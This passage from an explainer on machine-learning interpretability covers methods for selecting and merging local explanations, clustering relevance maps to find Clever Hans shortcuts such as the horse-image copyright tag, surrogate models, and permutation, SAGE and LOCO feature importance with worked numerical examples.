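All three objectives have diminishing returns, so the greedy algorithm has the same kind of guarantee as in SP-LIME. For minimum loss, the guarantee applies to the reduction in error, not the error that remains. If the best set would reduce an average error of 100 to 5, the greedy algorithm might reduce it only to 40 and still satisfy the guarantee. It did better in tests on four datasets with 100 LIME explanations and *k* = 5, where it achieved 97% to 99% of the best possible case coverage. Its average error on the cases used for selection was 1.25 to 2.08 times the lowest possible, but Seppäläinen and colleagues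 report that the difference largely disappeared on new cases.

Unlike feature coverage, case coverage checks explanations against the model's outputs. But it can overstate how well a set explains the model, because it uses whichever explanation fits each case best, and finding that explanation requires knowing the model's output. For a loan model that outputs only "approve" or "reject", an explanation that always predicts "approve" and one that always predicts "reject" would together cover every application, since one of them is always right, but they would explain nothing.

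Measuring fidelity on new cases is a stricter test, because the choice of explanation can't depend on the model's output. Seppäläinen and colleagues match each new case to the most similar case in the original data and use that case's explanation. They also measure instability, the average error an explanation makes on the five nearest neighbours of the case it is assigned to. High instability means a small change in the input can make the explanation wrong.

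### Tests on twelve datasets

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested ExplainReduce on twelve datasets on subjects such as air quality, used-car prices, spam and particle physics, using models including neural networks and random forests. Half the datasets had numerical outputs and half had categories. For many of the datasets, about five explanations matched or exceeded the fidelity of the full set of 500 on new cases. Fidelity improved quickly up to about five explanations and little after that. Choosing explanations by any of the three objectives worked better than choosing them at random, and the balanced objective gave nearly the best coverage with good fidelity and stability.

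A random sample of about 500 local explanations was usually enough to find a good small set, even in datasets with more than 100,000 cases. Sampling avoids much of the work that SP-LIME does in explaining every case first.

In one test, the researchers generated data in four clusters, each with its own linear rule, so they knew what the right explanations were. They asked for four explanations, and ExplainReduce recovered coefficients close to those of the original rules and matched most new cases to the right rule. In another test, four explanations of a model that classifies sprays of particles agreed with physical theory, for example that wide sprays are more likely to come from gluons than from quarks. This agreement makes the model's behaviour look sensible, but it is weaker evidence that the explanations describe the model accurately, because the researchers didn't know what rules the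 model had learned.

The results were less favourable for the Adult dataset of census records, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A single linear model had better fidelity on new people than even the full sets of local explanations. But it was within the error tolerance for only about 60% of the people in the original data, so its good average hid a poor fit for the rest. The local explanations had better fidelity and coverage than the linear model on the original data. Some of their difficulty with new people may therefore come from matching each person to the nearest known case, a method that Seppäläinen and colleagues admit has "obvious limitations".

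ExplainReduce's balanced version matched or beat SP-LIME and two other methods in fidelity on nearly every dataset. The result against SP-LIME is unsurprising, because Ribeiro and colleagues designed SP-LIME to show users important features, not to predict outputs.

### Choosing explanations by integer programming

Li and colleagues give each local explanation a region containing every case within a fixed distance of the case it explains. The user sets the maximum number of explanations and the minimum fidelity each must reach within its region. Integer programming, a method for solving problems made up of yes-or-no choices, then finds the set whose regions contain the most cases. The user can demand higher fidelity, but more cases will then have no explanation.

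In one experiment, the researchers explained a random forest that sorted people into four patterns of Parkinson's disease progression and a fifth group without the disease. With the minimum fidelity set at 90%, the chosen explanations met it but covered only 40% to 50% of people. Decision trees fitted to the whole model covered everyone, with about 70% fidelity.

These figures don't show that the chosen explanations are better than a tree for the people they cover. A tree with 70% fidelity overall could also have 90% fidelity for the 45% of people who are easiest to explain and about 54% for everyone else. When the model predicted only whether a person had Parkinson's disease, the chosen explanations did no better than the trees. Integer programming is also slow. Seppäläinen and colleagues report that it took hundreds or thousands of seconds on tasks that ExplainReduce and SP-LIME finished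 in a few seconds.

### Merging rules with GLocalX

The methods described so far choose among the local explanations without changing them. *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) instead merges them into new, more general ones. It starts with a local explanation for each case, written as a rule such as "if the applicant is an office clerk aged 50 or over, deny the loan". It then repeatedly finds the two sets of rules that apply to the most similar groups of cases and tries to combine them.

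If two rules give the same answer, GLocalX widens their conditions and drops any condition that only one of them has. For example, "deny office clerks aged 50 or over" and "deny anyone aged 40 or over" become "deny anyone aged 40 or over". If two rules give different answers for the same case, GLocalX keeps the one with higher fidelity and narrows the other. Suppose the higher-fidelity rule is "deny anyone aged 25 or over asking for at least 10,000", and the other is "accept managers aged 20 or over asking for more than 8,000". GLocalX narrows the second to "accept managers aged 20 to 25 asking for 8,000 to 10,000".

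This removes more than the overlap between the two rules. A 40-year-old manager asking for 9,000 fitted only the second rule before, and now fits neither. GLocalX gives such cases the more common answer by default. It keeps a merger only if it doesn't worsen a score that rewards fidelity and penalises long rules, and at the end it discards the rules with the lowest fidelity.

Setzu and colleagues tested the method on several datasets, among them COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants, including whether they reoffended. The table shows how well different sets of rules reproduced a random forest's predictions for 649 held-out defendants.

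| Explanation | Number of rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All local rules together | 1,515 | 65.8% |
| GLocalX | 6 | 87.0% |
| Pruned decision tree | 30 | 88.6% |
| Full decision tree | 452 | 90.6% |
| CPAR, an algorithm that learns rules directly | 53 | 90.8% |

Simply combining all the local rules worked badly, probably because many of them were misleading when applied to cases other than the ones they explained. GLocalX did much better with six rules. It was 1.6 points less faithful than the pruned tree, but with 649 cases that difference could easily be due to chance.

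Even six rules can be hard to understand. One of those that Setzu and colleagues print predicts that men under 45 with at least four prior offences will not reoffend. Another makes the same prediction but also requires a minor charge, so it covers only men the first already covers. A third predicts that anyone who has spent less than a certain time in prison will reoffend, and some men fit both this rule and the first. GLocalX uses the most accurate matching rule, so readers need to know each rule's accuracy to work out the prediction.

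More recent methods build global rules differently. *CFIRE* (2025) finds features that are often important together in local explanations and turns these combinations into rules. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) builds global rules for language models that judge text. Its local rules list the concepts for and against a decision, and an algorithm combines these rules and verifies the result.

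*CFIRE* points out that different local explanation methods give different explanations of the same prediction. A representative set therefore depends on both the method that produced the explanations and the algorithm that chose among them. Two sets with equally high coverage could give a user different ideas of what the model relies on.

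## What does grouping many explanations show?

SP-LIME's way of counting features doesn't work for photographs, because the patches in one picture don't correspond to those in another. Researchers can instead compare whole explanations and group the images in which the model relied on the same places.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) call their version of this Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his questioner's reactions for the answer. Researchers use the name for models that get the right answer by using a shortcut.

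### How SpRAy works

SpRAy starts from relevance maps, which are feature attributions for an image's pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues calculate them with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output score backwards through its layers. Each unit divides its share of the score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a share of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. Each unit passes on its whole share, so the pixels' scores add up to the original output score.

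The analysis then has six steps:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of one class, such as "horse".
2. Shrink the maps to the same size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 × 20 squares and got similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.
3. Build a similarity graph, in which a link joins two maps if either is among the other's nearest neighbours.
4. Form the graph Laplacian, *L* = *D* − *W*. The matrix *W* has a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere, and *D* has each map's number of links on its diagonal.
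5. Calculate the eigenvalues of *L* and read the number of groups from them.
6. Assign each map to a group, and inspect the images and maps in each group.

Step 5 works because each separate group of maps adds one eigenvalue of zero to the Laplacian *L*. If each map *i* gets a number *v*ᵢ, then *v*ᵀ*Lv* equals the sum of (*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ)² over all linked pairs. This sum is zero only when linked maps have equal numbers, so maps in the same group must share a number, but each group's number can be chosen independently.

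Suppose maps 1, 2 and 3 are all linked to each other, and map 4 is linked only to map 5. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros correspond to the two groups. Adding a link between maps 3 and 4 changes them to about 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17. Only one zero remains, but the second value is still small and the third is much larger. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so users look for this jump, called an eigengap, instead of counting zeros.

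### The horses and the copyright tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues studied two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patterns, and the other was a neural network. The Fisher vector classifier's average precision on horses was 80.5% and the network's was 81.6%, so the test scores gave no reason to prefer the network for this class.

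The relevance maps showed that the network relied on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier often relied on a copyright tag at the bottom of the picture. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse images had such a tag, in both the training and test data, and nobody noticed the tags when the benchmark was established.

People first found the tag by inspecting individual relevance maps. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) used such maps to compare the two kinds of classifier on this benchmark and to look for flaws in the data. SpRAy later recovered the tag automatically. It divided the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four groups: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding scenery; tags in upright pictures; and tags in wide pictures.

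Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the finding by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car "horse". Across the test images, that classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the horses with tags than of those without. The tag made little difference to the network.

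The edits show that the tag itself changes the output, and the comparison across the test images shows that this effect was not limited to a few chosen pictures. The groups reflect the classifier as well as the photographs, because neither the raw images nor the network's maps separated in the same way.

The Fisher vector classifier must have found many untagged horses, because it could not have reached an average precision of 80% by recognising only the fifth of horse images that were tagged. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that it would probably fail to detect horses in the real world, although it found the untagged horses partly from hurdles, which would be missing in a field.

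The hurdle pictures also show why maps can be more informative than scores. Both classifiers did better on horse pictures with hurdles, but only the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the hurdles. The network's maps highlighted the horses themselves, photographed from the front in mid-jump. The scores alone would suggest that both classifiers relied on the hurdles.

SpRAy separated a group of aeroplane images in which the network relied on the borders. Inspecting maps by hand for all 20 classes had not revealed this. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the others by copying the pixels along their edges, which for aeroplanes usually produced plain blue strips.

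To check whether the network was using the borders to recognise aeroplanes, the researchers filled them in other ways. Random noise reduced the network's aeroplane score the most, and sky blue reduced it much less. On pictures without aeroplanes, plain borders of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score. The shortcut came from how the researchers prepared the images, so another test set prepared the same way would also have contained it.

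### Ranking a thousand classes

A person can compare the eigenvalues of 20 classes by eye, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) therefore gave each class a separability score. They divided the class's explanation maps into groups in several ways, measured how far apart the groups were relative to the spread within each group, and averaged the results. A high score means the model probably handles some images of the class very differently from the rest.

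They tested the ranking on the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random, judging for themselves whether each class contained a likely shortcut. Within the top 20, the score predicted well which classes had one. In the other two sets, likely shortcuts were rare, and the score predicted them about as well as chance. The score can therefore help a developer decide where to look first, but a class with a low score may still contain a shortcut.

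High-scoring groups included garbage trucks with the same watermark, cartons with Chinese characters across the picture, and stoles (a kind of shawl) worn by mannequins. In another test, Anders and colleagues planted the flaw themselves. They trained ten models to read handwritten digits, and for each model they gave 20% of the examples of one digit a distinctive colour. Six of the ten classes got high scores. Some of the other models had hardly learned the colour. But the model trained with coloured 8s often mistook other digits in that colour for an 8, even though its score was close to zero.

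A distinct group also doesn't prove that a cue matters much. Adding the garbage-truck watermark to every validation image barely changed accuracy, even though the watermarked trucks formed a clear group with high relevance on the mark. By contrast, adding the cutting pattern from the "jigsaw puzzle" class made accuracy collapse. A developer who finds a suspicious group still has to change the cue and check how the model responds, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag.

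### How well SpRAy recovers hidden groups

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions. They built sets of 1,000 images, split into two classes, in which a known cue matched the label for 490 images in each class but not for the other ten. They trained a classifier on each set and used SpRAy to separate the ten from the 490.

The table shows how many of the ten exceptions in each class ended up in the right group, and how many other images were wrongly placed with them. These counts were calculated from the group sizes and percentages in the study.

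| Task | Cue | Exceptions found in the first class | Exceptions found in the second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 10, with 0 others | 9, with 2 others |
| Not smiling or smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 6, with 24 others | 7, with 5 others |
| Healthy tissue or tumour | Colour typical of one hospital | no usable group | 8, with 3 others |
| Not blond or blond | Gender | no usable group | no usable group |

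SpRAy worked nearly perfectly for background brightness but did not work at all for gender, which a classifier has to infer from many features of a face. Percentages for the large groups make these failures easy to miss. Of the unsmiling faces that SpRAy assigned to the common group, 99.1% belonged there. But it placed only 94.4% of all unsmiling faces correctly, less than the 98% it would have placed correctly by putting them all in the common group.

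The watermark result surprised Delzer and Bender because SpRAy's best-known example is a copyright tag. In that example, a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag and the rest had none. Here, every face had a watermark that varied only in faintness, and just 2% of each class broke the pattern. The researchers suspect that ten varied images were too few to form a consistent group.

Small groups can't fully explain SpRAy's failures. A second version of each set split one class evenly by the cue, with 250 images in each half. SpRAy again produced no usable groups for gender, and none for the watermark. For healthy tissue, only 71% and 65% of the images in its two groups belonged there, compared with about 50% by guessing. But in the tumour class of the same set, it grouped nine of the ten exceptions together, along with two other images.

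The researchers also used a real medical dataset, in which a classifier judges the maturity of ovarian follicles. A follicle's size is closely related to its maturity but is not a valid criterion for it. SpRAy's groups for the two unusual combinations, large immature follicles and small growing ones, were 76% and 63% correct.

Sometimes SpRAy grouped images by a cue other than the intended one. A black bar across a few tissue images, all of them healthy, stood out more than the hospital's colour. The blond and non-blond faces often separated by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender count these groupings as failures because they wanted labels for a particular cue. The groupings could be useful to a developer looking for any shortcut, but nobody checked how much the classifiers depended on these other cues.

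Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots after trying many settings and different layers of the model. Clearer relevance maps didn't reliably give better groups. The researchers also knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could repeat their results.

### Adding up relevance over named parts

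SpRAy compares maps position by position, so the copyright tag on the horse pictures appeared in two groups, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that a watermark in a different corner of each picture would probably be split across several groups. Their alternative, Segment Attribution Tables, groups relevance by image content instead of position.

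A separate program first outlines and names parts of each image, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". The method averages the relevance of the pixels in each part, so that a large part doesn't score highly just because of its size. It then averages each part's score over many images.

A part's average relevance depends on how the method treats images that lack the part. Suppose a watermark appears in 15 of 100 images and a mane in 90, and in those images the watermark's relevance averages 10 and the mane's averages 5. If missing parts count as zero, the averages over all 100 images are 1.5 for the watermark and 4.5 for the mane. Averaging only over images that contain the part is better for finding a rare shortcut, and averaging over all images is better for describing what usually matters.

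Hinns and Martens tested the tables on classifiers trained to tell horses from zebras. They added watermarks in random corners of some zebra pictures and varied the share that had one. The watermark stood out clearly in the tables once about 15% of the training zebras had one. Accuracy stayed fairly stable up to 25%, and at that level removing the watermarks from the test images changed it by only 3.6 percentage points. When every training zebra had a watermark, removing them from the test images changed accuracy by 50 points, because the classifier called every picture without one a horse.

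At 15%, the classifier still used real features such as the eyes, so the watermark had little effect on its accuracy. But the accuracy test probably understates the risk, because it included no watermarked horses. The tables gave an earlier warning, though under favourable conditions, since every zebra in the images they summarised had a watermark and the researchers had listed "watermark" as a part to look for.

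They also tried the method on photographs of actions, where the training pictures nearly always showed climbers on rock walls and divers under water. They compared a classifier trained on these pictures with one also trained on other settings. The second gave more relevance to the person in all three actions examined, but both still relied heavily on the background. The comparison didn't need a test set from new surroundings, but it did need a program that could find and name the right parts. If the program misses or misnames a part, or outlines a whole animal when the shortcut is one detail, the table can be misleading.

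### What grouping adds to a small selection

If a fifth of the images have a copyright tag, a user who reads ten randomly chosen explanations has an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag, but the chance falls to 18% if only 2% of the images have one. A user who does see one could still take a single map centred on a corner for a fluke. A group of such maps shows that the model uses the corner repeatedly, and the size of the group shows roughly how often. Grouping would help most with rare cues, but Delzer and Bender's tests suggest that SpRAy is likely to miss them unless they are very simple.

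Grouping can find a shortcut only if it appears in the images being explained. A hospital that analysed only photographs of unmarked moles would never learn that its classifier relied on surgical ink. Developers should therefore analyse images from both the training data, where any shortcut the model learned must appear, and the place of use.

Someone also has to recognise that the cue is wrong. When Anders and colleagues divided ImageNet's "swimming trunks" class into 32 groups, the two most distinct contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained bare male torsos, which often appear with swimming trunks but shouldn't identify them. Anyone can see that this cue is wrong, but the follicles are harder to judge. A group of large follicles labelled "growing" would look sensible to most people, and only someone who knew that maturity depends on the layers of cells around the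 egg would see a flaw.

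## How is a whole model summarised?

A developer can summarise the whole model without selecting or grouping explained predictions. The summary can be a surrogate model, scores or curves for the input features, or a list of concepts the model responds to.

### Surrogates

To make a surrogate, a developer runs the model on many cases and trains a simpler model on those outputs instead of the true labels. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced an early method of this kind, TREPAN, which turns a neural network into a decision tree.

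An ordinary tree-learning algorithm runs short of data as the tree grows, because each question divides the remaining cases. Four levels of yes-or-no questions split 300 patients into 16 groups of about 19. TREPAN avoids this problem because the network can label as many new cases as needed. To choose a question deep in the tree, TREPAN generates random cases that fit all the earlier answers and runs the network on them, so it always has at least 1,000 cases.

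TREPAN extends the tree where this could improve fidelity most. A branch's priority is the share of cases that reach it, multiplied by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch with 10% of the cases and 50% disagreement (0.05) therefore comes before one with 40% of the cases and 10% disagreement (0.04). A question in the tree can combine several conditions, such as "does the patient have at least two of these three symptoms?". Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 questions in their tests.

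| Task | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the TREPAN tree | Accuracy of a tree trained on the labels | Fidelity of the TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| DNA sequences that switch genes on | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| DNA that codes for proteins | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

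The TREPAN trees averaged only 9 to 12 questions, yet they were more accurate than trees that a standard algorithm learned from the labels. But on Eshbaugh's insurance data, the linear surrogate was less accurate than a linear model fitted to the real costs. Imitating a complex model can therefore make a simple one either better or worse at the task.

High fidelity also doesn't show whether the complex model has started to go wrong. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using data from the middle 80% of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 (R²) both within that range and on the top tenth of incomes. The network predicted prices better than the surrogate within the range but worse on the top tenth.

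### The trade between size and fidelity

A larger surrogate can imitate the model more closely but is harder to read. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the choice as a single quantity to minimise, which amounts to

lack of fidelity + λ × complexity.

Complexity might be the number of rules or the depth of a tree, and a higher λ favours simpler surrogates.

Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, measured this trade using trees that end in small linear models instead of single answers. In one test, the quantity to predict was

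*y* = *x*₁ + 4*x*₂ + 3*x*₂*x*₃

plus a little noise, with every feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. Raising *x*₂ by one unit adds 4 + 3*x*₃, which can be anything from 1 to 7. A single linear model has to use the average slope of 4 everywhere, and this leaves 15% of the variation in *y* unexplained. If a tree divides *x*₃ into *k* equal ranges and fits a linear model in each, the unexplained share falls to 15%/*k*². Two ranges should therefore give an R² of about 0.963, and 16 should give 0.999.

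Herbinger and colleagues' trees achieved these values when they imitated a model with the same formula. When they imitated XGBoost, a complex model made up of many trees, one of the algorithms reached an R² of 0.963 with about 2 linear models, 0.981 with 7 and 0.991 with 14. A reader would have to study about 12 more linear models for an R² gain of 0.028.

A complicated surrogate doesn't prove that the model is complicated, because the surrogate's size also depends on the data sample and the algorithm. In 100 repetitions with the same settings, the largest of these trees had between 8 and 17 linear models. In another test, the data followed four linear rules exactly, one for each group of cases. Two of the algorithms found the groups and needed only four linear models. The other two divided the cases by a different feature, needed many more linear models and still had lower fidelity.

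Some models can be summarised with perfect fidelity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that converts a random forest into the smallest single tree that gives the same answer for every input. But even checking whether a given tree matches a forest on every input is NP-hard, and the smallest matching tree may still be too large to read.

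An additive surrogate uses curves instead of questions. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) fits functions of the form

*F̂*(*x*) = *h*₀ + Σ *h*ᵢ(*xᵢ*) + Σ *h*ᵢⱼ(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) + …

to a model's outputs. Each *h*ᵢ is a curve for one feature, so it can show, for example, that predicted risk rises with age only after 60. Each *h*ᵢⱼ describes how two features act together. Adding more of these terms raises fidelity, but a reader can no longer consider each feature separately.

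### Groups and features that a surrogate misses

A surrogate with high overall fidelity can describe the model badly for some groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) tested tree-based and additive surrogates on several datasets and found that their fidelity for particular groups differed from the average by up to 13.5%.

A surrogate is also limited to the features that the developer gives it. Model A from the two-cue example follows a clinic's camera mark and ignores the lesion's shape. A tree given both cues can reproduce model A perfectly with one split on the mark. Without the mark, the best tree splits on the lesion's shape. The two cues agree in 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77% of the collected cases, so this tree has a fidelity of 77%. It looks medically sensible but describes a rule that model A doesn't use. Developers can build a surrogate without true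 labels, but they need to include every feature that might matter.

### Permutation importance

A feature summary gives each feature a score or a curve instead of imitating the whole model. The best-known score is permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a paper on software for calculating such scores, define the permutation importance of feature *j* as

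PFIⱼ = E[*L*(*Y*, *f*(*X̃*ⱼ, *X*₋ⱼ))] − E[*L*(*Y*, *f*(*X*))].

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is, and E is the average over cases. *X̃*ⱼ is feature *j* with its values shuffled among the cases, and *X*₋ⱼ is the other features, unchanged. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the importance is the drop in accuracy. Shuffling is random, so developers repeat it and average the results.

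The table applies this to models A and B. Shuffling a cue breaks its link with the label, so a model that follows that cue is then right only half the time.

| Model and data | Accuracy | Accuracy with the camera mark shuffled | Accuracy with the lesion's shape shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, collected data | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| B, collected data | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| A, in use | 50% | 50% | 50% |
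| B, in use | 80% | 80% | 50% |

On the collected data, the camera mark has an importance of 45 points for model A, and the lesion's shape has an importance of 30 points for model B. A developer can see from these scores that the models work differently, which their accuracies alone would not show. But the mark scores higher than the shape even though it is the worse cue, and only someone who knows that the mark isn't a symptom would reject model A.

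### What a model uses and what improves its score

When model A is in use, the camera mark's permutation importance falls to zero, although the model still bases every answer on the mark. This happens because permutation importance measures how much a feature contributes to a model's accuracy, and the mark no longer helps model A answer correctly.

A developer can find out what a model uses by measuring changes in its predictions instead of changes in its accuracy. Shuffling the mark changes half of model A's answers, both on the collected data and in use. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between a feature's importance for a model's predictions and its importance for the model's performance. Measuring changes in predictions doesn't require labels, so a hospital could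 do it with its own patients' data before anyone knows their diagnoses.

Both kinds can use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's winnings among its members. If *v*(*S*) is the value of knowing only the features in a set *S*, and there are *p* features in total, feature *j* receives

φⱼ = Σ [|*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *j*. This is the average amount that *j* adds when the features join the group one at a time in a random order.

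SHAP, the feature-attribution method, applies this rule to a single prediction, with *v*(*S*) as the model's average output when only the features in *S* are fixed. Suppose model A outputs 1 for "malignant" and 0 for "benign", and its average output is 0.5. Fixing the mark moves the output up or down by 0.5, and fixing the lesion's shape doesn't move it at all. A common global summary is the mean absolute attribution,

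(1/*n*) Σᵢ |φⱼ(*xᵢ*)|,

which for model A is 0.5 for the mark and 0 for the shape. These scores are the same on the collected data and in use. Taking absolute values matters because the positive and negative attributions would otherwise cancel out.

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) applies the same rule to performance. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define *v*(*S*) as the reduction in average loss when the model has the features in *S* instead of none. Model A's average squared error on the collected data is 0.25 with neither cue, when it always outputs its average of 0.5, and 0.05 with both cues. SAGE divides the difference of 0.20 between the mark and the shape.

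An exact calculation has to consider every possible set of features, and 20 features have more than a million sets. Covert and colleagues instead sample random orders of the features and stop when the estimates stabilise.

### Correlated features

In the collected data, the camera mark and the lesion's shape usually agree, so the mark's importance depends on how the developer removes it. The table shows this for a developer who starts with model A.

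| How the developer removes the mark | Accuracy without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle it among all cases | 50% | 45 points |
| Replace it with the mark from a random case with the same lesion shape | 66% | 29 points |
| Train a new model without it | 80% | 15 points |

A replacement from a case with the same shape still carries some information about the label. It matches the shape 77% of the time, so it matches the label in 0.80 × 0.77 + 0.20 × 0.23 ≈ 66% of cases. Burk and colleagues call this method conditional feature importance. Training a new model without the feature is called leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO.

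These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The 45 points measure how much model A depends on the mark, and the 29 points how much it depends on what the mark adds to the shape. The 15 points measure how much held-out accuracy a developer would lose by training a new model without the mark. In use, that new model would be 30 points more accurate than model A.

Each method also has a weakness. Shuffling can create impossible cases, such as a one-room flat of 200 square metres, and the model may behave oddly on inputs unlike its training data. Conditional replacement avoids these cases, but the developer has to estimate how the features depend on each other. LOCO gives two duplicate features a score of zero each, however useful they are, because a new model can always use the one that remains.

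SAGE requires the same choice about how to remove features. If it averages over all marks regardless of the lesion's shape, the mark gets the full 0.20 and the shape gets nothing. Covert and colleagues' definition instead averages over the marks that usually go with the known shape. Knowing the shape then moves model A's expected output to 0.77 or 0.23, which reduces the loss from 0.25 to about 0.161. The shape adds 0.089 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after the mark, so its SAGE value is the average, 0.045, which is more than a fifth of the total even though model A ignores shape.

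Covert and colleagues acknowledge that unused features can get credit this way and suggest that this may sometimes be desirable. Their practical algorithm ignores correlations between features for speed, and they note that this makes the scores reflect more of how the model works and less of how informative each feature is.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, regard this credit as a serious fault. They generated data in which the outcome depended on only one feature, and a second feature had a correlation of 0.6 with the first. The version of SAGE that respects correlations gave the second feature a clearly non-zero importance. In theory, its share is 18%, the average of the 0.6² = 36% of the variation it explains when added first and the 0% it explains when added second.

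One proposed minimal rule is that a feature should get zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known. The Shapley value breaks this rule, while LOCO and conditional feature importance are designed to follow it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly warns against choosing features by their global Shapley scores, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen.

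This criticism is mainly about learning from data, for example when a biologist wants to know which genes affect a disease. Burk and colleagues distinguish that aim from explaining one fitted model and from explaining what a training procedure tends to produce. The rule doesn't solve the problem for someone deciding whether to trust model A. It requires the lesion's shape to have some importance in the data, because shape adds information to the mark, but model A never uses shape.

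### Averaging over several models

Models with nearly the same accuracy can give quite different importance scores. A researcher with ten such models can average their scores, or average their predictions and calculate the scores of this combined model. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, show that combining the models first usually gives more accurate scores. For LOCO with squared error, and ignoring the error that comes from having a limited number of test cases,

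error of the combined model's score = (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*B*) × error of the averaged scores,

where *B* is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their outputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, combining the models first reduces the error by 45%. The reason is that averaging predictions makes the model itself more accurate, while averaging scores keeps the errors that the models have in common on average.

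Simulations confirmed the advantage for LOCO and SAGE. It was much smaller for permutation importance and conditional feature importance, which take the difference between two losses of the same model, so most of the model's error cancels out.

Paillard and colleagues also predicted the body mass index of 46,382 people from proteins in their blood. Ten models combined had an R² of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.54 for the individual models. The combined model's importance scores identified two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat. When the researchers averaged the individual models' scores instead, the importance of these proteins was hard to distinguish from zero.

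These results are useful to scientists, but a hospital that installs only one of the ten models should be careful with them, because the combined model's scores describe a different program. Averaging could also hide a fault that only the installed model has, such as an unusually strong reliance on gender.

### Effect plots

An importance score doesn't show whether a higher value of a feature raises or lowers the prediction. An effect plot does. The usual version, a partial dependence plot, sets feature *j* to the same value *v* in every case and averages the model's outputs:

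PDⱼ(*v*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *f*(*v*, *x*ᵢ,₋ⱼ).

Repeating this for many values of *v* gives a curve. For a model that adds 12 euros of rent per square metre, the curve for size is a straight line with that slope.

The average can hide a feature's effect when that effect depends on another feature. In Herbinger and colleagues' formula, *y* = *x*₁ + 4*x*₂ + 3*x*₂*x*₃, the plot for *x*₂ has a slope of 4, although the real slope ranges from 1 to 7. The plot for *x*₃ is flat because *x*₂ averages zero. Yet when *x*₂ is 1, raising *x*₃ from −1 to 1 adds 6 to the output. Permutation importance would show that the model uses *x*₃, so it helps to look at it alongside the plots.

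Correlated features are a problem here too. Suppose the rent model ignores the number of rooms, but each extra room usually comes with 20 more square metres. A partial dependence plot for rooms is a horizontal line, which is correct, but drawing it requires predictions for unlikely flats, such as eight rooms in 40 square metres. Averaging only over realistic flats avoids this, but the curve rises by 12 × 20 = 240 euros per room for a feature the model never uses. Fumagalli and colleagues derive this effect for linear models in general.

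All these feature summaries need inputs that mean something on their own, such as age or income. A user would learn nothing about how a model recognises zebras from a curve for the brightness of one pixel.

### Testing a concept that the user supplies

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures how a neural network responds to a concept such as "striped". It has five steps:

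1. Collect examples of the concept and some random images for comparison. Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 examples from a search engine, and the examples don't have to come from the training data.
2. Run the network on them and record the activations, the internal numbers that one of its layers produces.
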